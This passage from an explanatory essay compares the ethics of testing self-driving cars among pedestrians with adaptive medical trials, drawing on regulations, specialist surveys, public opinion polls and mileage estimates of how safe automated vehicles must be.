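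Koopman and Widen cite two European reports whose principles would protect those people without requiring their consent. A German government commission concluded in 2017 that authorities shouldn't license automated cars unless the cars are expected to cause less harm than human drivers. A 2020 report for the European Commission added that no category of road user should face a higher risk than before, even if total harm falls. Both principles are hard to apply to new software, because nobody can measure its death rate beforehand.

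### What testers have to do

California requires companies that test self-driving cars to hold a state testing permit, carry $5 million in insurance or an equivalent guarantee, and report collisions. Companies that test without anyone in the driver's seat must also notify local authorities. The United Kingdom allows tests on public roads if the vehicle is roadworthy and insured, and a driver or operator, inside or outside the vehicle, is ready to take control. Neither requires companies to get consent from pedestrians or approval from a research ethics committee.

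Koopman (2023) told a US congressional committee that existing regulations put no meaningful limits on companies developing self-driving cars. That is an overstatement for California, which took away Cruise's driverless permits later that year. But the state acted after a woman was badly hurt, whereas an ethics committee must approve a medical trial before it starts.

### What trial specialists think of changing the odds

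Medical specialists also disagree about how to treat people fairly in a trial. *Clinical trialist perspectives on the ethics of adaptive clinical trials* (Legocki, Meurer and colleagues, 2015) surveyed people from an American project to design adaptive trials in emergency medicine, and 53 of the 64 invited took part. In 2011 the respondents rated, on a 100-point scale from "definitely not" to "definitely", whether such trials had ethical advantages and disadvantages for patients, researchers and society. Some also took part in group discussions.

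| Group | Ethical advantages for patients? | Ethical disadvantages for patients? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 academic statisticians | Possibly to probably not | Probably to definitely |
| 6 consultant statisticians | Probably to definitely | No definite ones |
| 22 clinicians | Probably to definitely | Probably not |
| 20 officials, patient advocates and others | Probably to definitely | Probably not |

The clinicians disagreed with the academic statisticians, but the widest split was between the academic and consultant statisticians, who gave opposite ratings on five of the six questions. The academics worried that patients who joined early would be treated differently from those who joined late, and that doctors might guess which treatment was ahead and steer particular patients into or away from the trial. Clinicians and consultants put more weight on giving fewer patients an ineffective drug.

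Informed consent was another point of dispute. An academic statistician expected the forms to become "a mess" if they had to explain how a patient's chances would change during the trial. A consultant replied that a form could describe the rule for changing the odds, so it wouldn't need rewriting each time they changed, and doubted that patients fully understand any trial's design. Legocki and colleagues cite evidence that patients often confuse research with treatment even when the odds are fixed at 50:50. If so, consent in ordinary trials is already less informed than it is supposed to be.

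The survey is a weak guide to what specialists in general believe. It included only five academic statisticians and six consultants, so replacing one or two of them could have changed the results. About ten respondents were also investigators on the project, and Berry, the advocate of adaptive trials, co-wrote the paper. The survey included no ethicists or ethics committee members, and the specialists had to guess what patients would think. Legocki and colleagues mention a separate study in which people were more willing to join a hypothetical trial if the odds of assignment would shift towards the better treatment.

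### How safe the public wants the cars to be

*How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (Liu et al., 2019) asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk from self-driving or human-driven cars. Respondents wanted self-driving cars to be safer. According to Koopman and Widen's account of the results, self-driving cars four to five times as safe as human drivers might be tolerable, but they would have to be a hundred times as safe to be broadly accepted.

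A company could hardly show that its cars meet the higher standard for deaths. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, its fleet would have to drive 27.5 billion miles without a death, which would take more than 130 years at Waymo's pace of 4 million miles a week. The lower standard would require between 1.1 and 1.4 billion miles without a death, or five to seven years at that pace. For injury crashes, Waymo's cars are already about five and a half times as safe as human drivers, according to the company's own comparison.

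Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in a paper also called *How safe is safe enough?*, ran three studies with 4,566 people and again found that consumers were reluctant to use self-driving cars unless they were extremely safe. They attribute this partly to distrust of algorithms and partly to most people's belief that they drive better than average. Nees found a similar belief among American drivers in 2019. Most people in his online sample wanted self-driving cars to be safer than they considered their own driving to be before the cars were even allowed on public roads.

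A driver who believes she has half the average crash risk will see a robotaxi with 10% less risk than average as 80% more dangerous than driving herself (0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8). If she is right about her driving, her reluctance to ride in it makes sense. The same reasoning doesn't apply when she is on foot, because the robotaxi then replaces another driver, whose expected risk is average. Surveys about buying or riding in a self-driving car are therefore weak evidence of what risk a pedestrian should accept.

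Koopman asked for a similar level of safety, 10 to 100 times that of human drivers, but for different reasons. He expected the public to notice each person a machine killed but not the people it saved. He also wanted a wide margin in case the real world turned out to be harder than the tests, a reason that would hold even if nobody overrated their own driving.

### People on foot, and what polls can't settle

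BikePGH, a group that represents cyclists and pedestrians in Pittsburgh, surveyed local people in 2017, when Uber and others were testing self-driving cars there. Respondents who had encountered one while walking or cycling expected more safety benefits than those who had not. Familiarity may have reassured them, but people who liked the technology may also have been more likely to notice the cars or answer the survey. An uneventful encounter is also poor evidence about rare crashes. In the discussion with colleagues, Koopman warned that even an hour's smooth ride can make people trust a car too quickly.

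National polls have been less favourable, and responses have shifted with the news. The American Automobile Association (AAA) found in late 2017 that 63% of American drivers would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. That rose to 73% in a 2018 poll taken a few weeks after the death in Tempe. In the same poll, 63% of adults said they would feel less safe walking or cycling near such cars. By early 2025, 61% of drivers were afraid to ride in one, 13% would trust one and 26% were unsure, so how favourable the result looks depends on how the unsure are counted.

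Even a perfectly worded poll measures only what people think. In the Moral Machine, the best-known survey about self-driving cars, millions of people around the world chose whom a car should hit in an unavoidable crash, such as an old person or a young one. The German commission had already rejected any such choice based on age or sex. Widen said of the survey that "no serious person thinks you get ethics from a poll".

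A majority also can't consent for everyone else. People who object to a medical trial can stay out of it, but if 70% of a neighbourhood approved of a road test, the other 30% would still have to use the same crossings. So would children like the girl in Santa Monica, whom pollsters don't survey.
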